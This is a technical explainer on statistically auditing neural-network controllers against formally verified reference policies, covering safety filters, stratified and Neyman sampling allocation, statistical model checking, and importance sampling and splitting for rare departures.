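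The rest of that plan, with one step of the simple controller added at the end, becomes the next backup. If the model is exact, the system reaches the state predicted in the plan, so the new backup also satisfies every constraint. A run that begins with a safe plan therefore has one at every step. The argument doesn't depend on any property of the network, so it holds even if the network is untrained.

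In the braking example, the stored plan could be "brake to a standstill". At 43 m and 20 m/s, the network proposes to coast once and then brake. The vehicle would start braking at 41 m and needs 40 m to stop, so the filter accepts. At 41 m, the network proposes the same thing, but the vehicle would now start braking at 39 m, so the filter rejects the proposal and the vehicle brakes.

The cost condition caps the excess at 90% of the cost incurred in the previous step, so the planned total cost keeps falling. Clement and colleagues prove that the system then also converges to its target.

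This is a nominal guarantee, meaning that it assumes an exact model, perfect measurements and a safe plan at the start. It also assumes that the simple controller is safe in the final region. Clement and colleagues established this last assumption for a robot arm and a vehicle among obstacles, but for a quadcopter and a chain of masses they only checked it at a dense set of sample points.

#### How often the network's proposals are applied

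The guarantee would still hold if the filter rejected every proposal, so it does not measure how useful the network is. To measure usefulness, Clement and colleagues ran 3,000 episodes of up to 100 decisions for each trained network, and ran the predictive controller from the same initial states. They repeated the comparison on 300 episodes with a deliberately poor initial plan. In the table, extra cost is relative to the predictive controller.

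| System | Proposals applied | Extra cost, network and backup | Extra cost, backup alone | Poor initial plan, network and backup | Poor initial plan, backup alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 99.1% | 0.10% | 1.59% | 0.85% | 11.2% |
| Chain of masses | 98.7% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.88% | 70.6% |
| Vehicle | 98.3% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 18.0% |
| Robot arm | 97.2% | 0.26% | 0.00% | 5.3% | 71.3% |

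For the robot arm, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 94.3% on the average share of applied proposals and an upper bound of 2.8% on the average cost difference. For each network, the two bounds hold jointly with 95% confidence. Of the 2.8%, 2.5 percentage points are the inequality's margin, which depends only on the number of episodes. The results varied so little that a method using the variance would have given much tighter bounds.

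In the original test, a small cost difference is weak evidence for the network because the backup alone did almost as well. The backup was carrying out a nearly optimal plan that the predictive controller had supplied at the start. The runs with a poor initial plan are more informative because the network had something to improve.

The share of applied proposals also depends on how strict the filter is. The filter applied 97.1% of the proposals for the arm with the permitted excess in cost, but only 4.4% without it. Most of the proposals that the stricter filter rejected were therefore safe and had only a slightly higher cost than the backup. An auditor who counted every rejection as a safety departure would have wrongly failed a good network.

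The rate also applies only to states that the filtered system visits. Without the filter, the networks violated a constraint in 0.6 to 7.0% of episodes, while the filtered system never did. A high share of applied proposals therefore does not justify removing the filter.

Networks trained to imitate the predictive controller's plans for the arm never reached the target without the filter. All the training examples for the arm started at rest, so these networks had no examples of what to do when it was already moving. Among the networks trained directly on the model, recurrent ones, which build the plan step by step, succeeded in 91% of episodes, and feedforward ones, which produce it all at once, succeeded in 76%. With small errors in the measured joint positions and speeds, the predictive controller's success rate fell by 49 percentage points while that of the unfiltered recurrent networks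 did not change, so a reference can be less robust than the network compared with it when the reference's assumptions fail.

### A certified copy of a robust controller

The predictive controller of Alsmeier and colleagues tolerates any input error up to 0.05. They use no filter and instead try to show in advance that the network's error never exceeds this limit.

The argument compares each state x with a nearby training point at distance r. If the network's error at that point is at most e, then its error at x is at most

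(L₁ + L₂) · r + e,

where L₁ and L₂ limit how much the outputs of the predictive controller and the network can change per unit of distance. For the chemical reactor, L₁ was 3.15, L₂ was 3.5 and e was 0.01. A spacing of r = 0.0060 therefore keeps the total at 0.05.

Only part of this is proved, because some of the constants come from samples.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An error of at most 0.05 preserves safety and stability | theorem, under its assumptions |
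| The error at every training point is at most 0.0014 | calculation at all 6.4 million points |
| The network's output changes by at most 3.5 per unit | calculation from the weights |
| The predictive controller's output changes by at most 3.15 per unit | estimate from 10,000 points |
| The region in which the predictive controller works | estimate from a grid |

The estimate of 3.15 could be too low, because the steepest place may lie between the sampled points. However, the measured training error was 0.0014 rather than 0.01, so the bound of 0.05 would still hold for a true value of up to about 4.6. The bound also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same smooth piece of the predictive controller, which is harder to ensure. The controller's output can have a kink or a jump where a different constraint becomes active, and even a dense set of training points may not include a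 close enough point on the same side.

Alsmeier and colleagues simulated both controllers from 100 initial states for 160 steps each, with the same disturbances for both. Over these 16,000 evaluations, the network took 0.59 ms on average and the predictive controller took 20.73 ms. The largest difference between their outputs was 0.00086, less than a fiftieth of the permitted error, and neither controller violated a constraint. The reactor needs a decision only every 30 seconds, so the network's speed matters mainly because it allows cheaper hardware.

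The 16,000 evaluations count as at most 100 independent samples, one for each run. Alsmeier and colleagues chose some starting points near the eight extremes of the region rather than at random. If that leaves 92 random starts, the test shows with 95% confidence that at most 3.2% of runs from random starts exceed the error bound. The simulation therefore supports the theorem and its estimated constants but could not replace them as the main evidence for the network.

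### A neural driver and a proved highway model

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) comes closest to a full comparison between a network and a formally verified permissive reference. The network drives a car on a highway and chooses whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate.

Their model extends the braking example to a moving obstacle. The car in front may brake at any time, the controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds, and its braking force may vary within limits. The car may keep its speed v only if

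gap > own stopping distance − front car's stopping distance + Tv,

where the gap excludes the length of a car. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a controller that follows such rules never hits the car in front, however long the trip. A tool called ModelPlex then turned the proved control envelope into a formula that a program can check for any state and action.

They used this formula in three ways. A monitor replaces a forbidden action with a fallback controller's action. A shield instead picks the allowed action that the network rates highest. Before deployment, a check based on a method by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer searches the whole safe region for states where the network would choose a forbidden action.

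#### No crashes in simulation, thousands of unsafe regions

The first network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs. The exhaustive search of the two-car case then took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of the state space in which the network chose a forbidden action. Simulations started from states in these regions produced 538 crashes.

The contradiction arose because the simulator's other cars followed a model designed for studying traffic jams, and they rarely or never braked hard. When Prebet and colleagues made them brake more often, the same network crashed in 99.6% of runs on its own and in none with either the monitor or the shield.

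A thousand runs without a crash support a claim that the crash probability is at most 0.3%, but only for traffic that hardly ever brakes. More runs in the original simulator would have lowered this bound, but it still would not have applied to traffic that brakes more often.

Counting the network's departures from the reference policy might have given an earlier warning. In the original simulator, adding the monitor lowered the average reward from 17.63 to 16.72, although the network had not crashed without it. This suggests that the monitor was overriding actions that the proof does not allow but that happened to be harmless in gentle traffic.

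The exhaustive search finds where unsafe decisions exist, but sampling is needed to estimate how often a car would meet them under a given distribution of traffic. The number of regions doesn't give a departure rate, because thousands of regions may together be tiny, or the car may never enter them.

#### Differences between model and simulator

Prebet and colleagues call such mismatches, including the behaviour of the other cars, the model-to-simulation gap. Another mismatch involved the action "faster", which accelerates the car in the specification but raised a target speed in the simulator. If the raised target was still below the current speed, the car braked. The researchers corrected this before training the networks in the experiments.

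They also trained a smaller network in the simulator with harder braking and more varied starting positions. It did not crash in 1,000 runs, but the exhaustive search still found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions, this time with up to five cars in front. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in the original simulator and 8,713 in the one with harder braking.

In 181 and 40 of these cases respectively, the car still crashed when it braked instead, which is impossible according to the proof. The crashes occurred because the simulator approximates continuous motion by moving each car in short straight steps. Whether a car crashed depended on the step length.

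In the braking example, such an error is 1 m with time steps of 0.1 s. A vehicle at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop. A simulator that moves the vehicle at its current speed for each step and then lowers the speed gives a stopping distance of 41 m, so a vehicle that starts braking with 40.5 m left crashes in the simulator but not in the model. A simulator that lowers the speed first gives 39 m and misses crashes that occur in the model. Steps of 0.01 s reduce the error to 0.1 m.

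An auditor can detect such gaps by running the reference itself in the simulator. The proof rules out failures that start inside the safe region, so any such failure means that the simulator differs from the proved model. A run without failures is less conclusive, because the reference could also avoid failure in an unrealistic simulator where no vehicle ever brakes.

### References with clocks

No published study appears to audit a neural network directly against a policy synthesised from a timed game. The cruise control work by Ashok and colleagues comes close, but UPPAAL Stratego learns only among the actions that the safe policy allows, so the learned policy cannot depart from it and there are no departures to count. An audit becomes necessary if an engineer then trains a network to copy that policy, or trains one without the restriction.

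According to *UPPAAi* (2026), UPPAAL 5.0 combines exhaustive checking, statistical model checking, timed games and learning in one program, all working on the same model. An auditor could use it to synthesise the permissive policy, let the network choose the actions, and estimate the probability that a run departs from that policy. The network would need the relevant clock values as inputs, because the allowed actions can change as the clocks advance, even if the rest of the state stays the same.

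## Dividing the sample budget among regions

A network may follow its reference policy almost perfectly in ordinary situations but depart from it often in a few difficult ones. If the auditor draws 10,000 states at random, nearly all of them will be ordinary and only a handful will be difficult. The auditor can correct this with stratified sampling, which involves dividing the state space into regions called strata, deciding how many samples to draw from each, and combining the regional departure rates into an overall rate.

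The regions must not overlap, and together they must cover the whole sampling distribution. The auditor must be able to sample from each region and must know the region's weight, the probability that a state drawn from the sampling distribution falls in it. For a uniform distribution over a rectangle, the weight is the region's share of the area. If the audit samples whole runs, the regions have to divide the starting states, because the auditor can't choose which states a run will visit later.

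### Ways to draw the regions

Distance to the safety boundary is a natural first choice for dividing the budget, because a small error in the network changes the action only near the line where the reference switches actions. In the braking example, the strip 0.1v metres wide below the reference's line makes up 1% of the rectangle of distances and speeds. The network that learned 0.09v departs from the reference in 10% of this strip and nowhere else. A sample of 10,000 states from the whole rectangle therefore contains about 10 departures, while 1,000 states from the strip contain about 100.

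The auditor can also divide states by the reference's action. The ACAS networks agreed with their tables far less often where the table advises a turn than where it advises no manoeuvre. With a permissive reference, this division can save many samples, because the departure rate is exactly zero wherever the reference allows every action, and the auditor doesn't need to sample there. Such states make up about 86% of the braking rectangle.

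A grid requires no prior idea of where the network errs, but with six variables, even ten intervals per variable give a million cells.

The auditor can start with large regions and split those where the results vary most, instead of fixing a grid. *Toward Optimal Stratification for Stratified Monte-Carlo Integration* (Carpentier and Munos, 2013) presents an algorithm that starts from a tree of possible regions, in which each region splits into two halves of equal weight, and decides during sampling which splits to use. More splits would make the estimate more precise if the auditor knew the best way to divide the samples among the regions. But the auditor has to learn this from the samples, and more regions mean fewer samples in each.

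Carpentier and Munos use a bound in which the error added by this learning is proportional to the sum of w^(2/3) over all regions, where w is a region's weight. For 1,000 regions of equal weight, the sum is 10. If the auditor instead keeps halving only the region nearest the braking line, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the sum stays below 1.71 however many regions there are. Using very small regions only near the line therefore adds much less error under this bound than using a fine grid everywhere.

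A few regions may be enough. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated a language model's error rate on exam questions from a small number of graded answers. It divided the questions into regions by how much a smaller model's answers varied over ten attempts at the same question. With two, three, five and eight regions, the mean squared error averaged 88.5%, 85.8%, 83.7% and 85.5% of simple random sampling's. The difference between five and eight may be noise.

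### The stratified estimate

Let region h have weight w_h and true departure rate p_h, and let the auditor find k_h departures in n_h samples from it. The estimate of the overall rate is

p̂ = Σ w_h · k_h/n_h.

Its variance is

Var(p̂) = Σ w_h² σ_h² / n_h, with σ_h² = p_h(1 − p_h).

If the auditor fixes the numbers n_h in advance and gives every region at least one sample, the estimate is unbiased, though a poor division makes it less precise.

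#### Proportional allocation

The simplest division is n_h = w_h n, where n is the total budget. The variance is then Σ w_h σ_h²/n. This is never worse than drawing all n samples from the whole distribution, which has a variance larger by

Σ w_h (p_h − p)² / n,

where p is the overall rate. The difference disappears because the auditor no longer leaves to chance how many samples fall in each region.

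#### Neyman allocation

To find the best division, consider what one more sample is worth. In a region that already has n_h samples, it reduces the variance by

w_h²σ_h²/n_h − w_h²σ_h²/(n_h + 1) = w_h²σ_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)].

The auditor can start with one sample per region and give each further sample to the region where it reduces the variance most. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that this procedure gives the smallest possible variance for any budget. Each further sample in a region reduces the variance less than the one before, so choosing the largest reduction at each step also gives the largest total reduction.

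For large samples, the reductions are equal when w_hσ_h/n_h is the same in every region, which gives

n_h = n · w_hσ_h / Σ w_jσ_j.

Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives each region h samples in proportion to its weight w_h times its standard deviation σ_h. With n samples in total, the variance of the estimate is (Σ w_hσ_h)²/n. If a sample in region h takes computing time c_h, the region's share of the samples is proportional to w_hσ_h/√c_h instead.

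#### An example with three regions

In an invented example, the network steers as well as brakes, and the reference rules out some action in every state. The auditor has 10,000 samples and three regions:

| Region | Weight | Departure rate | Standard deviation σ | Weight × σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.0284 |
| Approach | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.0126 |
| Boundary | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0040 |

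The overall departure rate is 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.0020 = 0.0047 per decision. The boundary region has 1% of the weight but contributes the most departures.

| Division | Open road | Approach | Boundary | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, boundary rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.00065 | 0.040 |
| Neyman | 6,315 | 2,797 | 888 | 0.00045 | 0.013 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.00054 | 0.007 |

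With proportional allocation, one more sample in the boundary region would reduce the variance about 160 times as much as one more on the open road. Neyman allocation moves samples until this difference is gone. Proportional allocation would need about 21,000 samples to reach the same standard error as Neyman allocation. Equal allocation is less precise for the overall rate but gives the best estimate for the boundary region.

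Carpentier, Munos and Antos (2015), in *Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling*, give the exact gain in variance from proportional to Neyman allocation. It is

Σ w_h (σ_h − σ̄)² / n, with σ̄ = Σ w_hσ_h.

If all regions have the same standard deviation, the two divisions are identical and there is no gain. In the example, the boundary region alone accounts for more than half of the gain.

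The gain can be small in practice. Liu and colleagues compared allocation rules on the same questions. Proportional allocation had 91.4% of the mean squared error of simple random sampling, equal allocation had 90.9%, and Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations had 82.8%. An auditor wouldn't know the true standard deviations, so they also tried guessing them from how consistently the smaller model answered, and got 83.7%. At one budget, the guesses gave a lower error than the true values. That can only be chance, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

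An auditor could take such guesses from an audit of an earlier version of the network. But if the guesses are bad, dividing the budget by region can give a less accurate estimate than simple random sampling. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tested models that detect duplicated code. With 200 test inputs, a Neyman design with regions based on the model's confidence had a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.025 for simple random sampling.

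### The right division depends on the goal

| Goal | Rule | Open road | Approach | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the overall rate | proportional to w_hσ_h | 6,315 | 2,797 | 888 |
| Estimate every regional rate equally well | proportional to σ_h² | 55 | 1,085 | 8,859 |
| Show that every region is below the same limit | equal numbers | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Find the worst region | equal at first, then only regions that may still be the worst | varies | varies | varies |
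| Find a first departure | everything in the region with the highest expected rate | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

To estimate every regional rate equally well, the auditor minimises the largest regional error by ignoring the weights and making σ_h²/n_h equal across regions. In the example, each regional rate then has a standard error of about 0.004. The overall rate has nearly the same standard error, which is more than eight times as large as with Neyman allocation because the open road gets only 55 samples.

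To show that the departure rate in every region is below the same limit, the auditor needs the same number of samples without departures in each. If 3,333 samples in each of the three regions contained no departures, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that no region has a departure rate above 0.0012. A region with a stricter limit needs proportionally more samples.

The auditor can sometimes identify the worst region early. Suppose the auditor plans a first look after 100 samples per region and finds 20 departures in the boundary region and 0 and 2 in the other two. With 95% confidence for all three intervals together, the departure rate is at least 11% in the boundary region and at most 9% in each of the others. The auditor can then use the remaining samples to measure the boundary region's rate more precisely. If the intervals overlapped, the auditor would keep sampling every region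 whose upper bound lies above the highest lower bound.

The easiest task is finding a single departure from the reference policy, which takes five samples on average in the boundary region, compared with 213 when sampling states from the whole distribution. But a departure found this way shows only that the departure rate is above zero.

A sampling method that finds more failures can estimate accuracy poorly, as a comparison by Asgari and colleagues shows. They tested 13 ways of choosing test inputs for 17 language models that classify code. One task was to recognise code that its programmers had marked as needing improvement. In the following results for that task, each method used the same measure of how unusual an input is. The best method for estimating accuracy had a typical error of 0.021, compared with 0.034 for simple random sampling, and both found about 80 failures in 200 inputs.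 A method that favoured risky inputs found 119 failures, but its accuracy estimate had a typical error of 0.132.

### When the rates are unknown

Neyman allocation depends on the same departure rates that the audit is supposed to estimate. One solution is to draw a small pilot sample from every region, estimate the standard deviations, and divide the remaining budget accordingly.

Using a pilot to set the allocation can go badly wrong when departures are rare. A pilot of 100 samples from the open road has a 90% chance of containing no departures. When that happens, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so Neyman's formula gives the open road no further samples. The estimate of the overall rate then omits the open road's contribution of 0.0009, about a fifth of the total.

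This also biases the estimate downward. If the pilot contains a departure, the initial estimate for the open road is too high, but the region then gets thousands more samples, which correct it. If the pilot contains no departures, the estimate stays at zero. Averaged over many audits, the estimated rate for the open road would be only about a tenth of the true rate.

Two changes solve the problem. First, the auditor adds one imaginary departure and one imaginary clean sample to each region's pilot, so that no estimated standard deviation is zero. With pilot counts of 0, 2 and 20 departures in 100 samples each, the auditor divides the remaining 9,700 samples into about 7,970, 1,367 and 363. Second, the auditor uses the pilot only to choose these sample sizes and leaves it out of the final estimate. The sizes are therefore fixed before the auditor draws any sample used in the estimate, so the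 formulas above hold exactly. The standard error is about 0.00051, still well below the 0.00065 of proportional allocation.

The best size for the pilot is unclear. According to Carpentier and colleagues, a pilot of order n^(2/3) gives the best guarantee across all possible problems, while one of order n/log n does better on any particular problem once the budget is large. For a budget of n = 10,000 samples, these sizes are about 460 and 1,090, ignoring constant factors.

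#### Upper-confidence rules

An adaptive rule avoids the choice by updating the division after every sample. The algorithm that Carpentier and colleagues analyse, MC-UCB, draws two samples from each region and then always samples the region with the largest value of

B_h = (w_h/n_h) · (σ̂_h + 2β/√n_h),

where σ̂_h is the estimated standard deviation. Without the second term in the bracket, the rule would aim for Neyman allocation but could abandon a region after a few clean samples. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for a region with few samples and shrinks as the region gets more.

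For yes-or-no results and a budget of 10,000 samples, the theory sets β to about 6.5. If the estimated standard deviations are close to the true ones, the three regions in the example get about 7,660, 1,870 and 470 samples, and the standard error is about 0.00047. This is close to the 0.00045 of Neyman allocation, but partly by luck. Even after 7,660 samples, the bonus for the open road is almost five times the region's true standard deviation, so it affects the division more than the data do. Carpentier and colleagues prove that the extra error compared with Neyman allocation becomes negligible as the budget grows.

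#### Thompson sampling and TS-Neyman

Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each unknown quantity, draws one value from each distribution, and acts as if the drawn values were true. A region with few samples has a wide distribution, so the algorithm sometimes draws a high value for it and samples it again.

TS-Neyman, the algorithm that Morikawa and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to the variance in each region:

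1. Draw at least two samples from every region.
2. For each region, draw a plausible variance σ̃_h² from an inverse chi-squared distribution, based on the samples so far and a weak prior.
3. Calculate how much another sample would reduce the variance of the estimate if σ̃_h² were correct, which is w_h²σ̃_h²/[n_h(n_h + 1)].
4. Draw the next sample from the region with the largest reduction, and return to step 2.

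They tested it on two artificial populations with five regions each. One had numerical losses and the other had yes-or-no errors at rates from 0.02 to 0.35. In a third test, a trained classifier labelled online comments, and the regions were fifths of the comments, ordered by the classifier's confidence. The budgets ranged from 100 to 2,000 samples. The table gives the mean squared error divided by that of Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations.

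| Method | Numerical losses | Yes-or-no errors | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 1.01–1.03 | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Gradient method with a minimum share for each region | 1.12–1.45 | 1.17–1.32 | 0.97–1.11 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.42 | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Pilot, then Neyman with estimated values | 2.23–3.90 | 3.79–37.9 | 1.32–15.7 |
| Greedy with estimated values | 1.69–2.37 | 4.66–78.8 | 1.79–33.6 |

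The greedy method works like TS-Neyman but uses the estimated variance instead of a random draw. If a region has an error rate of 0.02, two pilot samples from it will contain no errors 96% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, and the method never samples the region again.

The greedy method does worse relative to a well-divided sample as the budget grows, because the well-divided sample's error keeps falling while the abandoned region's error stays the same. On the online comments, the greedy method's ratio rose from 1.8 with 100 samples to 33.6 with 2,000. At 2,000, it took an average of 1,506 samples from the comments the classifier was least confident about, compared with 703 for Neyman allocation with the true values and 695 for TS-Neyman.

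With numerical data and five or ten pilot samples per region, the greedy method came within 2% of the ideal. This result gives an auditor little assurance, because departures are yes-or-no results and often rare. In the three-region example, even a pilot of 100 samples on the open road usually leads to the same failure.

TS-Neyman can't stop sampling a region this way, because its prior keeps the drawn variances above zero even when every sample is clean. The gradient method also avoids the worst errors, which suggests that it matters most to keep sampling every region, whether by random draws or by a fixed minimum. But none of the tests included error rates below 0.02, so they don't show how well TS-Neyman works at 0.001. Morikawa and colleagues prove that TS-Neyman's division approaches Neyman's as the number of samples grows, but their proof requires every region to have nonzero variance,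 which excludes regions without any departures.

They also warn that an algorithm optimising one average may neglect small groups that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum number of samples for each region. In the three-region example, Neyman allocation would give a region with a weight of 0.0001 and a departure rate of 0.5 about ten of the 10,000 samples.

### Bounds for many regions at once

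If the auditor reports a 95% bound for each of 100 regions, about five may be wrong, and the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 99.4%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error probability by the number of regions, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%.

The correction increases the samples needed per region only slowly as the number of regions grows. For a claim that the departure rate is at most 0.001, a single region needs 2,995 clean samples. With three regions, each needs 4,093, and with 100 regions, each needs 7,598. The total grows much faster because every region needs its own samples, so 100 regions need about 760,000.

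The auditor can bound the overall rate by multiplying each regional bound by the region's weight and adding the results. This bound is sound, but it can lose all the precision gained from Neyman allocation. In the three-region example, Neyman allocation typically yields 6, 56 and 178 departures, and adding the weighted Clopper-Pearson bounds gives an upper bound of about 0.0067 on the overall rate. A simple random sample of 10,000 states would typically contain 47 departures and give a tighter bound of 0.0060.

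The sum is so high because it sets all three regional rates at their upper limits at once. A normal approximation based on the stratified standard error gives about 0.0054, but it is not sound. An auditor who needs only a sound overall bound may therefore do better with a simple random sample.

With MC-UCB and TS-Neyman, the number of samples in each region depends on the results, so Clopper-Pearson intervals are no longer sound. The auditor can instead use a confidence sequence for each region, with the 5% divided among the regions.

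#### Regions drawn after seeing the results

An auditor who draws the regions after looking at the samples can make almost any network look good in part of the state space. Suppose a network departs from the reference policy in 0.1% of states, spread evenly across the state space. The auditor divides the space into 100 cells of equal weight and draws 100 samples from each. About 90 cells will show no departures. If the auditor then merges these cells into one region and reports 9,000 samples without a departure, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.00033, a third of the true rate.

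Fresh samples would reveal the mistake, because the auditor should expect about nine departures in 9,000 new samples from the merged region. An auditor who wants to adapt the regions to the network can therefore use part of the sample budget to define the regions and the rest to measure the rates, as with a pilot.

If drawing fresh samples is impractical, the auditor can instead list all possible regions in advance and correct for all of them. Ten rounds of halving give 1,024 small regions, or 2,047 regions counting the larger ones. To show a rate of at most 0.001 in any one of the 2,047, the auditor then needs 10,615 clean samples instead of 2,995, but can choose which regions to report after seeing the results.

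### Stratified sampling within statistical model checking

Dividing the starting states into regions doesn't help with randomness that enters during a run, such as brakes that sometimes fail. *Statistical verification of PCTL using stratified samples* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2018) shows how to stratify that randomness when checking properties written in PCTL, a temporal logic that can express probabilities.

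At each step, a simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose the next state. Suppose the brakes fail when the number is below 0.1. In ten independent runs that all brake at the same step, the brakes may fail in none, one or several. A stratified simulator carries out the ten runs together, divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and draws each run's number from a different interval, so the brakes fail in exactly one run. It randomly reassigns the intervals among the runs at every step, so each run on its own has the same probabilities as before. The average over the ten runs is still an unbiased estimate but usually varies less.

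*Statistical verification of PCTL using antithetic and stratified samples* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2019) added a simpler version that pairs the runs. If one run gets the number r, the other gets 1 − r, so the brakes never fail in both runs at the same step.

*STMC* (Roohi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) builds both methods into a tool that works with PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. The paper states a theorem that, for certain properties, the results of the runs in a batch are never positively correlated, so stratification can't increase the variance. One such property is "the network departs from the reference within 200 decisions".

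With 4,096 intervals at every step, the tool needed on average less than a third as many runs as with independent sampling. For an 8.5-million-state model of an embedded control system, runs fell from about 206,000 to 21,000 and computing time from 51 to 9 seconds. For a fault-tolerant circuit with 113 million states, runs fell from 213,000 to 73,000, but computing time stayed at about 16 seconds.

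The method is riskier when departures are rare. The tool uses the variance between batches to determine when to stop sampling. If the first batches contain no departures, the estimated variance is zero, and the tool reports that the rate is below the threshold, however low that threshold is. To guard against this, the user can set a minimum number of batches. Roohi and colleagues set it to two with 4,096 intervals, which gives 8,192 runs. That many independent runs without a departure would support only an upper bound of 0.00037 on the rate, so a pass at a threshold of 0.0001 would be unjustified.

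## Finding rare departures and retraining on them

When departures are rare, plain sampling needs a very large number of runs. The relative error of an estimated rate is its standard error divided by the true rate. With n independent runs and a small rate p, it is about

1/√(np).

Since np is the expected number of departures, estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 departures, however rare they are. At p = 0.000001, that means 100 million runs. If each run takes a hundredth of a second, one processor core needs almost 12 days to finish them. Showing only that p is at most 0.000001 takes about 3 million runs, provided none of them contains a departure.

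Importance sampling and importance splitting both produce more departures per run. Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulator and corrects for the change afterwards. Importance splitting keeps the probabilities unchanged and copies runs that get close to a departure.

### Importance sampling

Instead of the sampling distribution D, the auditor draws from a proposal distribution q, under which departures are more common. Each departure then counts with the weight

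w(x) = D(x)/q(x),

and the estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. The estimate is unbiased if q can produce every departure that D can produce.

Suppose the road is icy in one run out of 10,000, and the network departs from the reference in 10% of runs on ice and never on a dry road. The true departure rate is 0.00001. The auditor instead makes the road icy in half of the runs.

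| Road | Probability under D | Probability under q | Weight | Departure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 10% |
| Dry | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 | 0 |

Of 1,000 runs, about 500 are on ice and about 50 contain a departure. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001, with a relative error of about 14%. Plain sampling would need about 5 million runs to be as precise.

The same method works for random events during a run, where the weight is the product of the ratios for all the draws. Suppose each run has six brake commands, each fails independently with probability 0.1, and the network departs only if all six fail, which has probability 0.000001. If the auditor raises the failure probability to 0.5, all six fail in one run out of 64 on average. Each such run has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064, so the expected estimate is 0.000064/64, which is still 0.000001. Estimating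 this probability with a relative error of 10% now takes 6,300 runs instead of 100 million.

The gain disappears if the auditor also changes draws unrelated to the departure. If each run has 20 more brake commands that don't affect the departure, raising their failure probability to 0.5 makes the weights vary so much that the same precision takes about 127 million runs. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that importance sampling can do much worse than ordinary simulation. For long runs, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) therefore lets the proposal depend on the current state. On four test systems, its estimates were more accurate than those of plain sampling and other importance sampling methods.

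In theory, the best proposal draws only departures, in proportion to their probability under D. Every weight then equals the true rate, so a single sample would be enough. But as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out, constructing this proposal requires the rate the auditor wants to estimate. Algorithms therefore approximate the proposal from the departures they have found so far, and may underestimate the rate if there are others.

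#### Missing a second kind of departure

Suppose the crosswind follows a standard normal distribution, and the network departs when the wind exceeds 4 standard deviations from the left or 3 from the right. The true rate is 0.0014. The auditor knows only about the departures in wind from the left and draws winds centred on 4 from that side. Each draw has about a one in a trillion chance of being a wind of 3 or more from the right, so the estimate is near 0.00003, less than a fortieth of the true rate.

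*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that in problems of this kind the estimate settles near the probability of the known failures alone, while the measured relative error looks acceptable, so the underestimate does not show in the data.

The auditor can reduce the danger with a defensive mixture, drawing a share α of the samples from the region where departures seem likely and the rest from D. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If half of 10,000 winds came from D, about seven would be departures in wind from the right, each with a weight of about 2.

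Weighted results are no longer just 0 or 1, so Clopper-Pearson intervals don't apply. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove a replacement. With probability at least 1 − β, the true rate is at most

m + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where m is the average of the weighted results and V their sample variance.

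They tested it on a car following another. They took the starting states that should be safe if the car can brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that can brake at only 3 m/s². It crashed from 0.845% of those states. The region their algorithm learned for these crashes lay close to the edge of the supposedly safe set. The new bound approached the true rate much faster than the binomial bound from plain sampling. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the gain was small. With a million samples, the new bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, while the true rate was about 0.0137. The learned failure region had missed some failures.

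The failure rates in both tests were around 1%, and the method is less useful for very rare departures. At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound is always more than 8.6/n, so a bound of 0.000001 requires over 8.6 million samples even with a perfect proposal. Plain sampling needs about 3 million if none shows a departure. Some of this sampling is unavoidable if departures could be anywhere, because only the samples from D can rule them out where the auditor didn't think to look.

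### Importance splitting

Importance splitting breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. The auditor defines levels L₁ to L_m, each closer to a departure than the one before, with the departure itself as the last. A run has to pass through them in order, so

p = P(L₁) · P(L₂ | L₁) · … · P(L_m | L_{m−1}).

In the example with six brake commands, level i means that the first i commands have failed. The auditor starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first level. The auditor then starts another 1,000 runs from the saved states of those 100, about 100 of the new runs reach the second level, and so on. Multiplying the six shares, each near 0.1, gives an estimated probability of about 0.000001 that all six commands fail. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 5,400 partial runs per level, or 32,400 in all.

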